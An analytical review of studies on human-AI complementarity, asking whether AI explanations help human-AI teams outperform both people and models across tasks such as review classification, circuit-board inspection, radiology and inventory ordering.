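Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that complementarity should not be a goal in itself. They point out that researchers can measure it only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust her own judgment or the model's about a current patient. It also compares the team only with its own members, so a poor doctor and a poor model can achieve it while still performing poorly together. And it doesn't account for the size of the gain, the time and effort required, or whether the decisions are fair.

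Ferrario and colleagues propose that if a person and an AI have together outperformed either alone on a task, this is evidence that the pair forms a reliable process for that task. The idea comes from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A patient can't check a diagnosis that a doctor made with an AI, but she may reasonably accept it if doctors using that AI have a good record. The researchers would combine this record with other evidence, such as whether the gains last after the AI is updated and whether the doctors have suitable training.

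Their criticisms are convincing, but complementarity seems to be rather weak evidence of reliability. A team that is right 60% of the time is complementary if each member alone is right 55% of the time, but few patients would want to rely on it. A team that is right 94% of the time is far more reliable, yet it isn't complementary if the model alone is right 98% of the time. A patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis would learn more from the team's accuracy. Complementarity is more useful to a hospital deciding whether the doctor, the model or both should make the diagnosis.

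## Have explanations produced teams that beat both?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

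The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were more accurate than the AI, teams beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, teams fell short of it by 0.54. One research group in the sample had used the same design and an equally accurate AI for two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
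| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. But some of the contrast probably comes from the choice of baseline. If AI advice tends to move people only part of the way towards the AI's accuracy, the team will fall short of a more accurate AI. When people are more accurate than the AI, the team beats both if the advice helps at all.

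Showing an explanation made no significant difference to whether teams beat both the person and the model working alone, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. The researchers suggest that the field should put less effort into studying either. That suggestion goes further than the evidence, because the experiments with explanations differed from the others in their tasks, models and participants, and because an average near zero can result from some explanations helping and others doing harm. The researchers suspect that the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

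The sample has other limits. About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and the search ended too early to cover current language models. The sample also left out studies that hadn't tested the AI alone. Experiments that add or remove only the explanation give a clearer answer.

### Three tasks with evenly matched partners

Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). In earlier studies, the AI was often so accurate that people could improve just by copying it, and Bansal and colleagues wanted to avoid this weakness.

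The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Two tasks were to judge whether a review was positive or negative, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set. The third task was 20 questions from the LSAT, on which the AI was right 65% of the time. Some people worked alone. Everyone else saw the AI's answer and its confidence, in one of these versions:

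- No explanation.
- An explanation of the AI's answer. For reviews, this was highlighted words chosen by LIME, and for the LSAT, a short written argument.
- Explanations of the two most likely answers.
- An adaptive version, which explained only the AI's answer when its confidence was high and the top two answers when it was low.

For the reviews, the researchers also tested an adaptive version with highlights chosen by a person, in case the automatic ones were too poor to help. Each group had about 100 people. Participants in the review tasks earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus for getting more than 90% right, a score nobody could reach by copying the AI.

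The teams beat both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. The margin of error on the difference between the last two figures is about 1.5 points, so the explanations can have added little, if anything. No type of explanation did significantly better than showing the AI's answer and confidence alone on any task.

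Explanations did change which answers people accepted. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it made them about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious, so people learned to rely on it less. In a sample of comments, 30% of the people judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering LSAT questions.

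The explanations added little partly because the confidence scores were already very informative. The AI made seven of its eight mistakes among the 25 beer reviews on which it was least confident, and the book reviews had the same split. A person who read those 25 carefully and accepted the rest could miss at most one mistake. The adaptive explanations made people agree less often with low-confidence answers but didn't make people significantly more accurate.

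People also rarely used the explanations to check the AI. Of those whose comments the researchers analysed, about 5% described using the explanations to test the AI's reasoning, while 9% said they used the highlights to read faster.

### Predicting what a stranger will do

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) used tasks that gave people much less information. Half of the 300 participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the other half judged whether someone had a high income. Each person judged 50 profiles and learned after each one whether the judgement was right. A third of the participants worked alone, a third saw a model's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and an explanation from Anchor, the method that looks for a rule behind each prediction.

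The model's predictions helped people predict incomes but made no significant difference when they predicted reoffending. Explanations made no significant difference on either task. People followed the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when it erred, but explanations did not noticeably improve that sense.

Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the model on their own set of profiles. Ten of the 14 saw predictions without explanations, and four saw both. That difference could easily be due to chance, and so could some of the 14 successes. Thirteen of the 14 people were predicting reoffending, where the model was right only 69% of the time and a person could beat it by luck over 50 cases.

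Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, suspected that such experiments favour the model by testing it on the kind of cases it was trained on. They trained models on older defendants or longer biographies, then tested them both on similar cases and on younger defendants or shorter biographies. About 1,300 people took part in each of three tasks.

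| Task | Familiar cases: people alone | Familiar cases: model alone | Unfamiliar cases: people alone | Unfamiliar cases: model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant break the terms of pretrial release? | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Will a defendant reoffend? | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| What is this person's profession? | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with the model's help did significantly worse than the model alone in all three tasks. The gap narrowed on unfamiliar cases, in large part because the model did worse on them. In the pretrial task, some groups did slightly better than the model on these cases, but not significantly. People and models were evenly matched on younger defendants, but both were only a few points better than a coin flip, so combining them had little to add.

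Liu and colleagues also tested interactive explanations. People could change a defendant's age or number of arrests, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. People judging defendants found the AI's help more useful when they had this tool, but they were no more accurate than people with ordinary highlights. Those with the tool were more likely to name age and race as important and less likely to identify the features that mattered most to the model.

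People may have struggled because they found some of the model's patterns hard to make sense of. The model treated a violent charge as a sign that a defendant would comply with the terms of release, and in early interviews one participant thought it should be the other way round. The researchers suggest that people facing serious charges may take more care. Every group that saw the model's predictions also saw some explanation, so the study compares kinds of explanation and can't show whether any of them was better than none.

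### Matching parts of photographs

Two other studies report teams that did better than the model. The first, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), presents image classifiers whose explanations show how they decide. Such a classifier finds training photographs similar to the new one, matches small patches between them, and picks the most common label among the best matches. The explanation shows up to five of the matching photographs with the patches outlined. Two versions, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, match the patches in different ways.

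In the study, about 700 participants judged whether a photograph's label was right, given the classifier's confidence. Some also saw the outlined patches, some saw plain nearest neighbours, and some used a standard classifier with no explanation. To form a team, the researchers used the classifier's answers for the photographs on which it was confident and gave people the rest.

| Classifier and explanation | Everyday things: classifier alone | Everyday things: team | Bird species: classifier alone | Bird species: team |
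|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, no explanation | 86.1% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 87.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.0% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| EMD-Corr, outlined patches | 85.9% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| CHM-Corr, outlined patches | 85.4% | 87.9% | 85.5% | 86.3% |

Every team beat its own classifier on photographs of everyday things. But the most accurate team on both sets of photographs was the one without explanations, so the gains seem to come mostly from dividing the work by confidence. The teams were also not tested against people working alone, since the paper's "human-only" figures come from people who saw the classifier's label. And the team scores seem to count rejecting a wrong label as a success, although this leaves the bird unidentified.

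The outlined patches made people more willing to reject labels. On birds, people rejected 53% of the wrong labels with CHM-Corr, 41% without an explanation and 33% with nearest neighbours. They also rejected 14%, 10% and about 4% of the right ones, respectively. These averages give a d′ of about 1.2 with CHM-Corr, 1.1 without an explanation and 1.3 with nearest neighbours. By this measure, the nearest-neighbours group, which rejected the fewest labels, was at least as good as the others at telling which labels were wrong. But each group judged a different classifier on different photographs, so small differences between the groups mean little.

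### Factory inspectors and radiologists

The best result for explanations comes from a factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens plant in Switzerland to inspect pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from a model. Some also saw the model's heat map of possible defects. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. All the radiologists saw a similar score, and some also saw a heat map.

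The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards that a worker catches and the share of faultless boards that she passes. For X-rays, it is the average of the share with lesions and the share without lesions that are classified correctly.

| | Circuit boards | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy: model alone | 95.6% | 82.2% |
| Balanced accuracy: people with the score | 88.6% | 79.1% |
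| Balanced accuracy: people with the score and heat map | 96.3% | 83.8% |
| Wrong predictions that people overruled, without and with heat map | 86.4% and 96.9% | 57.7% and 50.8% |
| Right predictions that people overruled, without and with heat map | 6.5% and 1.4% | 27.6% and 17.9% |

In both experiments, people working with the model did slightly better than the model alone when they saw heat maps, and worse than it when they didn't. Neither experiment had a group working without the model, so they can't show that the teams also beat people alone.

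The heat maps helped mainly by stopping workers from overruling the model when it was right. The reported rates imply that the model was wrong on only five of the 200 boards. On average, workers with heat maps corrected about half a model error more than workers without them, and overruled about ten fewer right answers. The heat maps may have reassured workers that a board was fine, or shown them a real defect they would have missed.

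Whether the radiologists with heat maps beat the model depends on the measure. The model found five of the seven lesions and wrongly flagged three of the 43 clear X-rays, so it was right on 45 of the 50, or 90%. Radiologists with heat maps found more than six of the seven lesions on average but wrongly flagged about ten clear X-rays, so they were right on only about 79%. They score higher on balanced accuracy because it gives a missed lesion as much weight as about six false alarms. That may well be reasonable, since a missed cancer can be fatal and a false alarm may only lead to another scan. But the heat maps didn't help radiologists find more lesions. Those with and without heat maps both found 90.4%, and those with heat maps overruled fewer of the model's errors.

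The circuit boards were unusually easy to check because workers could compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on the faultless board. They took only about five seconds per picture. The workers averaged almost 14 years' experience, but this may not have been essential, because heat maps also improved the balanced accuracy of online workers without such experience by 6.3 points. Chest X-rays come with no faultless picture for comparison, and a highlighted shadow still needs interpretation.

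### Professionals and a misleading model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a systematically flawed model. Clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause in each case was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not.

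According to a summary of the study by Patient Safety Learning (2023), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used an ordinary model with explanations. With a deliberately biased model, it fell 11.3 points below baseline, and explanations did not make up for the loss. These figures compare clinicians only with their own baseline, so they don't show whether anyone beat the ordinary model.

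The explanations showed the model's flaw but didn't help clinicians see it. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, describes explanations that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians surely know that weak bones don't cause pneumonia, but they had to realise what the highlighted area meant while also trying to diagnose a patient. Most students in the husky experiment spotted a similar flaw, but they had trained in machine learning, and the researchers had asked them directly how the classifier worked.

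Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, found that three popular explanation methods did not improve professional fraud analysts' decisions about suspicious transactions. An earlier experiment with a less realistic set-up had led to more favourable conclusions.

### More recent medical studies

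Several other medical studies have compared plain and explained advice. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and even that gain might have come from practice, because the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

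In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients, with and without explanations of a model's suggested dose. Their decisions improved slightly but not significantly. With so few clinicians, the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a clearer benefit, but all the AI advice in the study was correct, so an explanation that persuaded people to accept everything would have looked like a success.

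The most encouraging recent study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), gave 101 radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

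Some of the second gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. That difference could account for up to five of the 7.2 points if radiologists followed the advice. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. Radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right, but the effect was no longer significant when the analysis included only cases on which all versions of the advice were equally right or wrong.

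The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors, but its figures on wrong diagnoses give little support for this. Radiologists followed about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and between 25% and 31% when they saw a plain diagnosis. When they saw a list of possible diagnoses, they followed GPT-4's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The main comparisons are between groups of radiologists, so they don't establish whether radiologists with GPT-4 beat GPT-4 alone.

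### Ordering stock with a language model

People working with a language model beat both people alone and the model alone in an experiment by Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. In a classroom game, 69 participants repeatedly decided how much of a product to order. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid for storage if they ordered too much. Demand could change suddenly, and some orders arrived late or never.

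A standard algorithm estimated demand from past sales and recommended an order. The language model could follow this recommendation or make its own. Each participant played three rounds, one in each of the three arrangements that involved a person.

| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, using the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person, using the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
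| Person, using the language model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who made the final decision with the language model's help did significantly better than either the language model alone or people who had only the algorithm. No one played without any algorithm, but people with no help would probably have done worse than those with the algorithm's advice.

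An average like this doesn't show that any one person beat both, because weaker players might have copied the language model while stronger ones ignored it. To rule this out, Baek and colleagues prove a lower limit on the share of people who gained from working with the model. Suppose, for example, that the model alone earns $90, and that 70% of people earn $100 or less without it, but only 30% do with it. Even if that 30% all come from the 70%, at least 40% of people must earn $100 or less without the model and more than $100 with it, so they beat both. In the actual game, the researchers estimate that at least 30% to 60% of people gained in this way, depending on the round.

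People improved on the language model when it misread the situation, for example by treating a lost order as still on its way. Its written reasoning might have made such mistakes easier to see, since a player could read that its plan still included a shipment that should have arrived long ago. But players may have noticed the missing stock without that help. The experiment can't show how much the reasoning helped, because everyone who saw the model's recommendations also saw its reasoning.

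### What separates the successes from the failures?

To fully test whether explanations produce a team that beats both, a study needs results for people alone, the model alone, the team with explanations, and the team without them. Most of the successful studies lack at least one of these results.

| Task | People alone | Model alone | Team without explanation | Team with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
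| Beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 82% | 84% | 89% | 88% |
| Everyday photographs (Nguyen and colleagues) | not tested | 85–86% | 88.6% | 87.2–88.0% |
| Circuit boards (Senoner and colleagues) | not tested | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Chest X-rays (Senoner and colleagues) | not tested | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Ordering stock (Baek and colleagues) | 0.466, with an algorithm | 0.482 | not tested | 0.534 |

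Only the beer reviews have all four results, and there the team beat both the person and the model without help from explanations. The people had enough skill of their own, and they used the confidence scores to decide where to apply it. In the inventory game, people also seem to have succeeded because they noticed things the language model missed. Neither success shows that people needed an explanation.

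Circuit board inspection is the strongest case in which an explanation seems to have raised a team's performance from below the model's to above it. Workers could compare the highlighted spot with a picture of how it should look in seconds. Predictions about defendants can't be checked this way, and explaining them never produced a clear gain. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify.

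However, the clinicians with the biased model lost accuracy even though they could see evidence of its flaw and had enough medical knowledge to recognise it. The inspectors only had to judge whether a marked part looked right, which was already their job. The clinicians had to work out from a highlighted area what the model was relying on, then decide whether this made its diagnosis wrong. Explanations may be more useful when they direct people's attention to what they are judging than when people must use them to find faults in the model.

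In the factory study, the heat maps helped mainly by keeping workers from overruling the model's correct answers, which also complicates the idea that explanations help teams by revealing the model's errors. When a model is right on 195 boards out of 200, a worker has far more to gain from learning when to accept its answers than from catching one more mistake.
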